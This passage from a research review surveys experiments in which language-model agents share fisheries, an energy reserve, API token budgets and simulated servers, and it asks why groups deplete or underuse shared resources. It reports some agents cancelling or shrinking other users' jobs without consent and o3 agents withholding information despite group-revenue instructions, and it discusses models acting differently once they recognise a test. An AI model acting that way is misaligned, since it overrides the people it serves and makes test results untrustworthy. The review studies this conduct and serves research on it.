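Across all eight models, the lake lasted and nobody starved in 52.5% of runs without rules and 75% of runs with them. The evidence for that gain is weak because the difference is no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons.

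Few groups survived on the harder lakes. In one version the lake's capacity falls to 65 tons, and the five agents can survive only by saving part of the early surplus. They survived in 5% of runs, with or without rules. In another version the capacity falls to 56 tons, which is too little to feed five agents. No group avoided starvation without rules, and 2.5% did with rules. Agents often proposed laws to remove members but then voted against those laws. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised the survival rate to 27.5%, as did letting the models reason at greater length. Failure on the 56-ton lake is poor evidence of overuse, because restraint alone could not have kept all five agents alive.

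The form of overuse had also changed. Under GovSim's original measure, an agent overuses the lake when it takes more than the whole group's sustainable catch. In Rehm's runs, at most 1.08% of harvests were that large. Yet without rules, the groups' combined catch exceeded the sustainable level in 21% of rounds on the basic lake and in more than half of rounds on the shrinking lakes. Step 2 describes this pattern, in which moderate catches add up to too much, better than it describes the outright grabs of 2024.

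### How far the scores are comparable

| | GovSim | SovSim, equal agents | GovSim-SelfGovern, basic lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Sustainable share of a full stock | 10 tons each | $15 each | 10 tons each |
| Talk | After each harvest | None | After each harvest |
| Immediate reward for leaving a unit | None | Three-quarters of what taking it pays | None |
| Minimum an agent needs | None | None | 7 tons a round |
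| What counts as success | The resource lasts | The pool lasts | The lake lasts and nobody starves |

SovSim's payments make restraint much easier. If *z* is the amount an agent takes in a round and *R* is what all four leave in the pool, the agent earns:

payoff = *z*/3 + *R*/4

An agent that takes one more $3 unit gains 1 point directly but shrinks the pool by $3, which lowers its quarter share by 0.75 points. Its net gain is 0.25 points, and each of the other three agents loses 0.75. The group is 2 points worse off in the same round, before any effect on regrowth. On GovSim's lake, by contrast, an agent keeps the full price of an extra ton and earns nothing from a ton left in the water until a later month.

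In SovSim, a group even scores more points by leaving more fish than sustainability requires. Taking the sustainable $60 every round earns the four agents 960 points over the game, while taking nothing earns them 1,440. GPT-4o's groups averaged 1,052, so they took less than the sustainable amount. A group can do well by responding to the immediate reward for restraint, with little thought for next round's supply.

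GPT-4o-mini performed very differently under different rules. When Curvo and colleagues ran the standard lake game with five GPT-4o-mini agents, the group emptied the lake in the first month every time. In SovSim, groups of equal GPT-4o-mini agents sustained the pool for all twelve rounds every time. Both studies used the same model, so better foresight is very unlikely to explain the difference. The payoff formula may not be the only reason, because the studies also differ in prompts, group size and the cap on what an agent may take. Still, SovSim's results alone can't show that newer models have become better at the original game.

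Rehm's basic lake is a fairer comparison. Without rules, the lake lasted with at least one agent left in 72.5% of runs across the eight models, five of which were the small versions in their makers' ranges. In 2024 the small models almost always failed in the first month or two. That looks like real progress, though the seven-ton minimum may have helped. GPT-5.4 Mini's agents took exactly seven tons each in every round of all five runs. Because seven is below the sustainable ten, agents that take only what they need will preserve this lake without considering anyone else.

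GPT-5.4 Mini's results on the shrinking lakes fit this explanation. All five of its runs without rules ended in the eighth round on the lake whose capacity fell to 65 tons, and all five ended in the seventh on the lake whose capacity fell to 56. Agents that kept taking about seven tons each while the lake shrank would fail at the same point every time. On the 65-ton lake, they needed to catch more than seven tons each while fish were still plentiful and save the difference.

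### Foresight or a familiar puzzle

Newer models may also do better because they recognise the game. Hardin's pasture has been a textbook example for decades, and Piatti and colleagues published GovSim's code and prompts in 2024, so later models may have trained on them. A model that has learned that the lesson is restraint could preserve the fish stock without working out how the group's catch will affect it.

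*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) raises the general problem that when a group of agents behaves as published accounts of an experiment would lead one to expect, the behavior alone doesn't show whether the agents worked it out or reproduced what they had read. Models can recognize games. When *Framing the Game* (2025) asked three models to explain their decisions in various scenarios, between 16.5% and 70.5% of the explanations, depending on the model, mentioned game theory or the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

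A model can mention a game without that recognition having driven its choice. To test whether it did, an experimenter has to change the wording and the payoffs separately. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with the prisoner's dilemma. When the options were called Cooperate and Defect, the larger models almost always cooperated, whatever the payoffs. When the options were renamed Circle and Square, all four models played a mixture of both. One model cooperated 2% of the time in the named game and 100% of the time when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task.

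Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, altered familiar games so that the well-known behavior was no longer the best choice. One was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally a rejection leaves both with nothing. In the altered version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it should have turned down any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models set its minimum acceptable offer at 40, and it was the only one trained specifically for reasoning. Two others moved their minimum partway toward 40, and two moved it in the wrong direction.

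These results make recognition a serious possibility, but neither study included a fishery, and Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The fishery studies give mixed evidence. Recognition should have helped most with the pasture, which is Hardin's own example, yet the 2024 models did worse there than at the lake. Of the eleven models that Curvo and colleagues tested on both games, five failed the famous fishery game but passed the obscure version about rubbish, and none did the reverse. Both results suggest that knowing the story was not enough to succeed, at least for models of that generation.

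Borah also replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral names. GPT-4o still sustained the pool in every run and GPT-4o-mini still destroyed it, so the role names alone don't explain those two models' behaviour. But the prompt still described the pool, its regrowth and the payoffs, from which a model could recognise a commons.

Other experiments make it just as doubtful that agents set their catch only by calculating the stock. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a statement to GovSim's prompts saying that the agents' relations with one another were neutral. The statement changed nothing about the fish, so an agent that only calculated the stock would have ignored it. In three-agent games, however, it lowered a combined sustainability score in 11 of 12 comparisons across four models.

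Predicting the other agents may not be enough either. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran GovSim without communication and compared two ways of telling agents to reason. Agents achieved a total gain of 207 when they predicted the others' actions and chose the best response, and 400 when they worked out a division of the resource from their shared situation and each took the part its role indicated. Yuan and colleagues argue that identical agents make the same prediction about one another and respond in the same way. For example, if all five expect the others to leave plenty of fish, all five may decide that they can safely take more. The better method did give the agents a hint by telling them to consider whether they should divide the resource.

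A game that looks like a fishery but rewards the opposite behavior would separate the two explanations more clearly. Suppose the lake refills to 100 tons every month, whatever the agents take. Agents that work out the consequences would take 20 tons each and leave nothing, while agents that follow the familiar story would take 10 tons each and waste half the supply. GovSim, SovSim and GovSim-SelfGovern don't include such a lake. An API quota that resets in full works the same way, and a model that held back from using it out of habit would leave capacity unused.

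## Whether short horizons, toy payoffs or prompts explain the depletion

The fishery results would be poor evidence about deployed agents if the models emptied the lake only because they expected the game to end soon, because the money was imaginary, or because of how the researchers worded the instructions. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on each of these explanations, though most use other games.

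### A known last month

If the fishermen know that month twelve is the last, any fish left in the lake afterwards are worthless to them. A group acting together would therefore empty the lake only in that final month, taking 10 tons each for the first eleven months and 20 tons each in the twelfth, for a total of 650 tons.

Agents that care only about their own catch have a reason to empty the lake much sooner. In month twelve they all take as much as they can, and each gets about a fifth of the fish. An agent that leaves one ton in the water in month eleven adds two tons to month twelve but gets only 0.4 tons of that, so it does better to take the ton at once. All five reason this way and empty the lake in month eleven. That makes month eleven the last month with any fish, so the same reasoning applies to month ten, and so on back to the first month, when each agent takes 20 tons. Game theorists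 call this backward induction. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves a similar result for a simpler game, in which players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit one another. If everyone knows which round is the last, a selfish player does best by never giving anything up.

Backward induction needs a known last month to start from. Suppose instead that there is always a chance *p* of another month, and that the other four agents take ten tons each until somebody overfishes, after which everyone takes all they can. An agent that overfishes can take 60 tons at once and leave nothing. If it keeps to ten, it can expect 10/(1 − *p*) tons over the rest of the game, which is more than 60 when *p* is above five-sixths. So an agent that expects the game to last more than six months can expect more fish by keeping to ten tons a month. GovSim's prompt gives no final month, so backward induction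 doesn't justify emptying the lake at the start, as the GPT-4o-mini agents of Curvo and colleagues did.

Most models don't reason back very far from the last round, even when they know which round it is. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models that their cooperation games would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time through round nine, then never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, where people typically do so 10% to 20% of the time. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round. Backward induction would also lead to this, but Affonso thinks the model treated each round as a separate decision. In a fishery, Gemini's pattern would empty the lake only in the final month, as Llama-3.3-70B's agents did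 in Borah's game.

A last-round effect can still ruin a group when success depends on the final move. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, used a game in which six players must together contribute 120 units over ten rounds or risk losing their savings. The Qwen3-235B agents contributed steadily for nine rounds, then almost all stopped. They reached the target in 2% of games, although repeating their round-nine contributions would have been enough every time. They were as likely to stop when the group still needed their contribution as when it didn't, so they seem to have responded to the round number rather than the state of the pool.

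Uncertain endings affect different models in opposite ways. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers raised the chance that a repeated prisoner's dilemma would end after each round from 10% to 25% and then to 75%. Gemini moved to unconditional defection, the optimal choice in theory when the game is likely to end soon, while OpenAI's model moved to unconditional cooperation. Cooperation can also last when the game's length is hidden. Models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cooperated in roughly nine out of ten decisions through all 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers first scored this as a departure from backward induction, but withdrew that comparison because the prompts never mentioned the game's length.

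### An energy reserve with a hidden end

Models might still guess that any simulation will be short. The energy-reserve game of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues is the best evidence on this, because it doesn't tell players when it will end and it shows what selfish players with different degrees of patience would have done.

Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 play households that produce and use electricity. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day, which it can store in its own battery or give to a shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh, 3 of which it can do without. Once it has used its battery, it is 2.75 kWh short and can request that amount from the reserve. If the four requests exceed what the reserve holds, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the rest from the grid at a high price.

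The reserve starts half full and can hold *K* kWh, which is 60 at first and falls somewhat under heavy use. If it contains *S* kWh in the morning, a renewable source adds:

renewal = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*)

This is the logistic rule, which fisheries scientists use for fish stocks. Renewal is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and greatest, at *rK*/4, when it is half full. With *r* at 0.611, the source adds 9.17 kWh to a reserve of 30 kWh, 6.9 kWh to a reserve of 15 kWh and 2.8 kWh to a reserve of 5 kWh. Once the agents have drained the reserve below half, further use slows its recovery, as it does at the lake.

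In the main experiment the researchers varied only *r*. They describe each condition by its demand-to-yield ratio, which is the 11 kWh that the four households lack each night divided by the greatest possible renewal. At a ratio of 0.8, everyone can draw all they need indefinitely. At 1.2, the households want 1.83 kWh a night more than the source can replace. They could close that gap if each gave up about half a kilowatt-hour of its flexible demand.

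The main outcome is the reserve gap. For each night the reserve closes below half full, the researchers divide the shortfall by the half-full level, and they average this over all 24 rounds. If half full is 30 kWh, a night that closes at 15 kWh counts as 0.5 and one that closes empty counts as 1. The table gives each model's average over ten runs, with a computed result for selfish players in the last column.

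| Demand-to-yield ratio | Greatest renewal (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 | Selfish players, discount factor 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| 1.2 | 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 |

The same models under the same prompt left the reserve intact when there was enough renewal, so the instructions alone did not make them drain it. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve became effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs. The households themselves paid for the depletion, buying more than 93% of their grid energy in the second half of the run.

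The average reserve fell below half full between the fifth and seventh of the 24 rounds. Agents planning to take more near the end would have waited much longer, so last-round reasoning is unlikely to explain the depletion.

### What patient selfish households would have done

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two benchmarks to find out whether the game's payoffs made depletion unavoidable. Both assign a loss of 1 to each kilowatt-hour bought from the grid and 0.5 to each kilowatt-hour of demand switched off, with no credit for a full reserve. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four households to minimise their combined losses over time. In the second, each household minimises its own losses, given what the others do.

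The planner kept the reserve gap at zero in all four conditions, so restraint was feasible. The selfish households did the same at a discount factor of 0.95, but at 0.90, when they cared less about later rounds, they produced the large gaps in the table. The payoffs therefore did not force the models to drain the reserve. The prompt also included a warning that heavy drawing lowers the reserve's future capacity "for everyone, including you".

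The researchers conclude that the groups acted like impatient optimisers, though they don't claim that the models contain a discount factor. The results could also mean that the agents expected the simulation to be short. A 10% chance that each round is the last affects a selfish player exactly as a discount factor of 0.90 does, so a perfectly patient agent that expected about 10 more rounds would also drain the reserve, while one that expected about 20 would preserve it. The prompt's instruction to each agent to keep its power on "for as long as the run lasts" implies that the run will end but doesn't say when. The benchmark comparison alone can't separate the two explanations.

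An additional condition makes both readings less convincing. The researchers raised *r* to 0.90, which made the reserve recover faster, and increased demand to keep the ratio at 1.2. In this condition, selfish households with a discount factor of 0.90 would have a reserve gap of only 0.193, but the models' gaps were between 0.630 and 0.717. Impatience could explain those gaps only if the models were much more impatient in this condition than in the others.

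Grok's results fit a simple habit better than any kind of optimisation. If every household requested everything it lacked every night, whatever the state of the reserve, the game's equations predict that at a ratio of 1.2 the reserve would be empty in the fourteenth round and the gap would be about 0.58. Grok's runs first emptied it in round 14.3 on average, with a gap of 0.576. With faster renewal, the same habit produces a gap of about 0.7, close to Grok's 0.717. Its agents may have met each night's demand without planning, which resembles step 2 of the argument from game to deployment. But the records of play aren't enough to identify the cause, and the researchers say that limited planning, a partial understanding of renewal or a failure to coordinate could each have produced the same pattern.

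Greater reasoning effort helped only one of the three models. At a ratio of 1.2, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's barely changed, but neither change was statistically significant. Too little reasoning may explain much of Gemini's depletion, but it doesn't explain GPT's or Grok's.

The benchmarks are limited too, because they cover only policies with fixed proportions, such as always requesting 80% of what the household lacks. This rules out draining the reserve for a few rounds and then changing behaviour. The search for the selfish solution was also approximate, so a fuller calculation could give a different discount factor at which selfish players start to drain the reserve.

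The researchers used one prompt, did not let the agents communicate and gave them no record of what the others had drawn. Communication helped people in Ostrom's laboratory, but a longer record might not help agents. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had seven families of small open models play repeated games for 200 rounds and varied how much of the past they could see. On average across six games, showing forty rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 8 percentage points in models trained on example answers, about 11 in models further trained on preferences or rewards, and about 1 in models with neither kind of training. One possible reason is that a longer record contains more defections to respond to.

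### Payoffs that nobody receives

The energy benchmarks don't address a weaker form of the objection to toy payoffs, which is that a model may have no reason to take imaginary money seriously, even if the incentives on paper favour restraint. If so, changing the payoffs should make little difference.

OpenAI's o3 evidently responded to imaginary money. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten agents tasks that required information held by other agents. Sending a piece of information cost nothing, and the instructions asked every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system. Groups of o3 agents completed 17% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative group, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When the researchers paid the sender an imaginary $1,000 for each piece, a tenth of what a completed task was worth, o3's output almost tripled.

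A model that changes its behaviour when the payoff numbers change may not be responding to the incentives, though. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They multiplied every penalty in a game by the same factor, which ranged from 0.01 to 1,000 across games. Like restating a price in cents instead of dollars, this shouldn't affect a player that cares only about the penalties. All five models changed their behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by 8 percentage points across the scales and Grok 4.20's by 64, from 27% to 91%. The largest changes came at the smallest scales, but the design can't separate the effect of the numbers' size from the effect of writing them with decimal points.

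GovSim's price of $1,000 a ton may therefore have influenced play in a way that a price in another currency unit would not have. The unit could also affect deployed agents, which may see the cost of a request as a fraction of a cent.

Huynh and colleagues found the opposite problem, with models ignoring a risk that should have affected their choices. In their game each player starts with 40 units, and if the group misses its target, there is a probability *p* that everyone loses what they have kept. When *p* is below one half, the players do best on average by contributing nothing. Yet four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every positive level of risk. When asked separately which strategy had the higher payoff, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk even though their contributions didn't.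 Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk, when contributing helps nobody, so although caution might explain contributions at low risk, it can't explain these. Knowing the consequences of an action was evidently not enough to change it, which is a problem for any account of the fishery that relies on foresight alone.

The best reply to the objection is that deployed agents don't receive payoffs either. If a coding agent uses up its company's API budget, the bill reaches it only if someone puts it in the agent's context. As in the game, the agent's information about the stakes comes from text. That text will be different from the game's, and may look more like the tasks developers trained the model on, so the objection is really about whether results transfer from one prompt to another.

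### Which changes of wording matter

Telling models how much the group can take before the stock shrinks can stop some of them from depleting the fishery. When Curvo and colleagues ran the fishery game without this information, nine of the twelve models they tested lost the fish within about two months. When they added the sentence from GovSim that states the limit, four of those nine kept the fish for all twelve months in every run. GPT-4o-mini went from lasting one month with a sixth of the possible catch to lasting all twelve with the full catch. Two older Llama models still failed in the first month.

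Other changes made little difference. Curvo and colleagues found no significant effect when they gave three models the instructions in Japanese. Huynh and colleagues replaced loaded phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones and removed the name of the game. The average contributions of four of the five models barely changed when the risk was above zero. The researchers then added an opening that told the player it was in a paid experiment where only its own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40 units, when there was no risk and contributing was pure waste.

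| Model | Original wording | Neutral wording | Neutral wording with a selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The original prompt didn't state the player's goal. Most of the models contributed an equal share of the target under that prompt, but three of them largely or almost entirely stopped contributing when given a goal. Even with a goal, Claude and Gemini resumed contributing about 20 units once there was a 10% risk.

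Surface wording can change the outcome, and goals don't always matter. GPT-4o-mini failed in the fishery but succeeded in the rubbish version, which changed only the story. Role labels can even have the opposite of their expected effect. Han and colleagues told some agents "You are cooperative" and others that they were selfish. At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when labelled selfish. At larger scales the labels had the expected effect on Claude and Gemini, but Qwen3-235B still cooperated 68 percentage points more often as a selfish player, and the researchers don't know why.

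Han and colleagues also used prompts in five languages. For each model, the effect of changing the payoff scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. Some of this difference may be due to framing rather than language, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts asked players to maximise a reward, while the others asked them to minimise a penalty.

Moral instructions have produced mixed results. *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* (ICML 2026) describes a commons game about shared computing resources. Some agents maximised their own payoffs, while others had instructions based on Kant's test of asking what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. The paper reports that models could reproduce this reasoning, but the results depended on how the Kantian agent was specified, and weaker models sometimes appeared to do better. Unlike the sentence from GovSim,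 a purely Kantian instruction leaves the agent to work out the sustainable amount.

In the information-sharing game, Yadav and colleagues replaced a general request to cooperate with three explicit rules: ask for everything you need, send what others ask for, and submit finished tasks at once. GPT-5-mini's output doubled and o3's rose by 83%, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's, which was already close to the maximum, rose by 2%. The o3 agents were able to do the work, since they completed 95% of the possible tasks when software answered their requests automatically. Although their instructions had included the goal of maximising group revenue from the start, they often withheld information, and 39% of their written reasoning contained language about withholding or bargaining.

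Reasoning mode can change cooperation as much as wording does. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1 and found that reasoning reduced cooperation and the punishment of selfish players. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, in which players pay into a pool that benefits everyone. More reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemini at the energy reserve and on Rehm's agents at the shrinking lake. The games may explain the difference. In a single round of a public goods game, a selfish player gains by contributing nothing, so better reasoning leads to that choice, but it can lead to restraint when the player will need the lake or reserve again.

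Any single failure rate is therefore almost meaningless outside its own prompt. GPT-4o-mini's survival rate at the lake is either 0% or 100% depending on one sentence in the prompt, and neither is the model's true rate.

### Whether models recognise a test

Models could also behave differently because they recognise that they are in an experiment, which could bias the results in either direction. If a model holds back to make a good impression, it would take less in the game than in deployment, and the games would understate the danger. But a model might instead play to win and take more fish than it would take of a real resource.

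Huynh and colleagues tested part of this by removing the name of the game. Most of the models played as before, so the name had not prompted them to contribute. The selfish-goal condition also told the models openly that they were in an experiment. At a 90% risk, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna still contributed about 20 units each, as they had under the original wording. But the same sentence mentioned the experiment and set the selfish goal, so the effects of the two could have cancelled out. Even the neutral version had rounds, a target and a lottery, which no real task would present in that form.

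A cleaner test would give a model the same shared resource twice, once labelled as a simulation and once presented as a live service with real users. Neither Huynh and colleagues nor Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues made that comparison. Until someone does, the possibility that models recognise a simulation is a reason to be less certain about the game results, but not to raise or lower estimates based on them.

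### The prompts that deployed agents receive

Deployed agents also run on prompts, so prompt dependence doesn't make them safe. A typical request to an agent describes one user's task without mentioning that other users' agents are drawing on the same service or how much they can take between them. The agents in the energy-reserve simulation had more information. They knew that there were four households with the same role, saw the level of the reserve and its expected renewal each round, and had a warning about overuse, but they still drained the reserve. However, switching off their own demand was the main way to save it, and their prompt also included a request to limit how much they switched off. A user who tells an agent to finish a job as fast as possible creates a similar conflict with conserving a shared resource.

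*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested prompts of this kind. In one of its environments, between four and 16 researchers each ask an agent to run a queue of jobs overnight, and all the jobs share an API token budget that is too small to complete them all. Each agent starts with its user's request, which conveys the importance of the jobs through deadlines and consequences rather than game payoffs. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result.

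When one coordinating agent handled everyone's requests, Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best result. When each user had a separate agent, the score fell to 30% if the agents could message one another and 7% if they couldn't. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 32%, 12% and 2%. Part of the gap may exist because the coordinator began with all the requests, while the separate agents had to ask.

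In the largest teams, most of these agents did nothing at all, rather than taking too much as the fishermen did. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Low scores were also associated with spending on jobs that the agents never finished. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent four to seven times per run. A forecast based on the lake would have correctly predicted that separate agents would share the budget badly, but been wrong about how. Restraint alone would have gained these users nothing, as with any fixed budget.

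Better instructions recovered much of the loss. When Paliskara and colleagues added an agent with no jobs of its own to direct the others, and told it to rank the work by value, teams of four and eight did better than the single coordinator. In a related experiment, four agents had to get software changes tested and merged before a deadline. Ordinary teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, Opus 5's teams reached about 97%, even without a lead.

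But someone has to set that order of priority. A company that runs all the agents that share a budget can write it into their prompts. Users at different companies who share a public service don't know one another's deadlines and can't write instructions for one another's agents. The service's owner can see the total load, and the model's developer can add a default instruction for all its customers, but neither knows which user's job matters most.

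## Agents sharing two simulated servers

Most commons games for language models use a stock that heavy use can destroy. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) instead has agents share two simulated servers with a fixed capacity per round. Of these experiments, it is the closest to ordinary shared computing.

Sixteen agents, all running on the same model, each have one job and four rounds to get it processed. In each round, an agent sends its job to server A, sends it to server B, or waits. If a server receives more requests than it can handle, a lottery decides which it accepts, and the rejected agents can try again in the next round. Each agent is instructed to complete its own job. The agents can't communicate or see one another's current choices.

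Server A goes down for two rounds and then recovers. All the agents read a status report that is two rounds old, so it lists A as working while A is down, and as down for the first two rounds after A recovers.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's actual capacity | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| A's capacity in the report | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| B's actual capacity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

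A group that made full use of both servers would finish all 16 jobs: four across the first two rounds, eight in the third and four in the last. If every agent believed the report and stayed with B after the recovery, at most eight jobs would finish. To do better, the group has to discover that A is working again, act on that, and divide its requests between the two servers. Ezaki and colleagues tested these three stages separately.

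### Discovering the recovery

With the basic instructions, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna missed 60.9% of their deadlines. The researchers then told the agents, in a 69-word description, that server A might start out unavailable, could recover once to a capacity of six and would then stay up, while server B would stay at two. Missed deadlines fell to 6.8%, even though the description didn't give the recovery time or tell any agent to try A. A reminder of about the same length that only restated existing rules reduced missed deadlines to 51.6%, so most of the improvement came from the information about recovery.

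In those runs the agents also saw how many requests each server had received, accepted and rejected in the previous round. When the researchers hid these counts, agents given the description still missed fewer deadlines than agents given the reminder, by 29 percentage points for Luna and 36 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

Ezaki and colleagues scripted the first two rounds so that chance differences in them would not affect whether agents discovered server A. Code sent every agent to B, which finished four jobs, and the remaining 12 agents chose freely in round three. Without the description, agents never chose A in 1,152 decisions. With it, the result depended on the layout of the status report. A short version gave one observation time for both servers, and at most 1.4% of choices went to A. When a longer version gave each server its own observation time and labelled the figures as delayed, Luna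 chose A 58% of the time and Haiku 99%.

Haiku's agents were better than Luna's at discovering the recovery but finished fewer jobs. In 11 of Haiku's 12 groups nobody used B, and the groups finished an average of 6.1 of the eight jobs possible in that round. Luna's groups, whose agents were divided about whether to try A, averaged 7.5.

### Acting on a shared success

In the second stage, code also controlled round three, sending one agent to A and the other 11 to B. Three jobs finished, leaving nine agents for the last round. The researchers ran that round with and without a record showing that A had just completed a job. The 69-word description said that a recovery would last, so the record was enough to show that A was available.

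The record raised the share of agents choosing A by 69 percentage points for Luna and 75 for Haiku. Missed deadlines fell from 34.1% to 14.1% for Luna and from 29.7% to 18.8% for Haiku. When Haiku's agents had the rule reminder instead of the description, the record raised the share choosing A from 0% to 100%, so they could use a discovery they had never made themselves.

The benefit was less stable than these figures suggest. Ezaki and colleagues ran the version with the longer report four times in October 2026. Without the record, between 27% and 52% of Luna's agents chose A. The record's effect on the last round ranged from a gain of 1.83 jobs to a loss of 0.25, because it added little when many agents were already trying A. In all four runs, the agents were nearly unanimous once they had seen the record.

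### Dividing nine jobs between two servers

In the last round, nine jobs remain, A can finish six and B can finish two. If *m* agents choose A and *b* choose B, the number of jobs completed is:

C(*m*, *b*) = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

At most eight of the nine jobs can meet their deadlines, which happens when the agents send either seven requests to A and two to B, or six to A and three to B. In all 24 groups of Haiku agents that had both the description and the record, all nine agents chose A, so each group completed only min(9, 6) + min(0, 2) = 6 jobs.

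This is a poor result for the individual agents too. When all nine choose A, each has a six-in-nine chance of success. If any one of them had chosen B instead, it would have been certain to succeed, and the group would have completed seven jobs rather than six.

The agents didn't know that only nine of them were left, so the researchers told them in another test. Haiku's agents still always chose A. The share of Luna's agents choosing A rose from 71% to 92% with the short report and fell from 100% to 80% with the long one, so the average barely changed.

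Eight jobs may be too high a standard, because agents with identical prompts have no way to settle which two of them should go to B. At best, each can choose at random. The independent-choice benchmark is the result expected if every agent chose A separately with the same probability *p*, and *p* had its best possible value. The number of agents at A then follows a binomial distribution, and the expected number of completed jobs is:

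Σ (9 choose *m*) × *p*^*m* × (1 − *p*)^(9 − *m*) × C(*m*, 9 − *m*), summed from *m* = 0 to *m* = 9

Here (9 choose *m*) is the number of ways to pick *m* agents out of nine. At *p* = 1 the formula gives six jobs, which was Haiku's result. At *p* = 0.5 it gives 6.37, so nine agents that each decided by coin toss would have done better than Haiku. The best value of *p* is about 0.741.

| Agents choosing A | Jobs completed | Probability when *p* = 0.741 |
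|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 7% |
| 8 | 7 | 21% |
| 7 | 8 | 30% |
| 6 | 8 | 24% |
| 5 | 7 | 13% |
| 4 | 6 | 4% |
| 3 or fewer | 5 or fewer | 1% |

Weighting each number of jobs by its exact probability gives an average of 7.40. Ezaki and colleagues also calculated what purely selfish agents would do if they knew the capacities and the number of competitors. In equilibrium, each would choose A with a probability of 0.81, and together they would complete 7.29 jobs on average. That is only about 0.1 fewer than 7.40, whereas the group completed 1.4 fewer when every agent went to A.

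The researchers repeated the last round with five models and 24 groups per condition. The table shows the average number of jobs completed. For the last column, each agent also received its own random number, with no explanation of what it was for.

| Model | No success record | Shared record | Shared record and a random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.29 | 6.04 | 6.08 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
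| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.12 | 6.00 | 7.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.21 | 6.00 | 5.71 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.88 | 4.88 | 7.42 |

With only the record, no model reached 7.40. Sol and Opus worked through the problem at a medium reasoning setting and crowded server A as the others did. Gemini's groups used both servers but sent 147 of 216 requests to B, the smaller server.

### Why an unexplained number helped two models

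A number in the prompt might help just by being there, or because each agent gets a different one. To test this, Ezaki and colleagues gave all nine agents the same number in some groups and nine different numbers in others. Across the 24 groups, each number appeared equally often in both conditions, so only the grouping of the prompts differed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Nine different numbers |
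|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol's agents tended to choose A when their number was low and B when it was high. In a similar test with numbers between 0 and 1, none of the agents with a number below 0.7 chose B, while two-thirds of those with a higher number did. When nine agents have different numbers, a few usually have a high one and choose B, but nine agents with the same number mostly make the same choice. In 17 of the 24 groups with a common number, every Sol agent chose A. In the other seven, most chose B, and those groups finished only two to four jobs.

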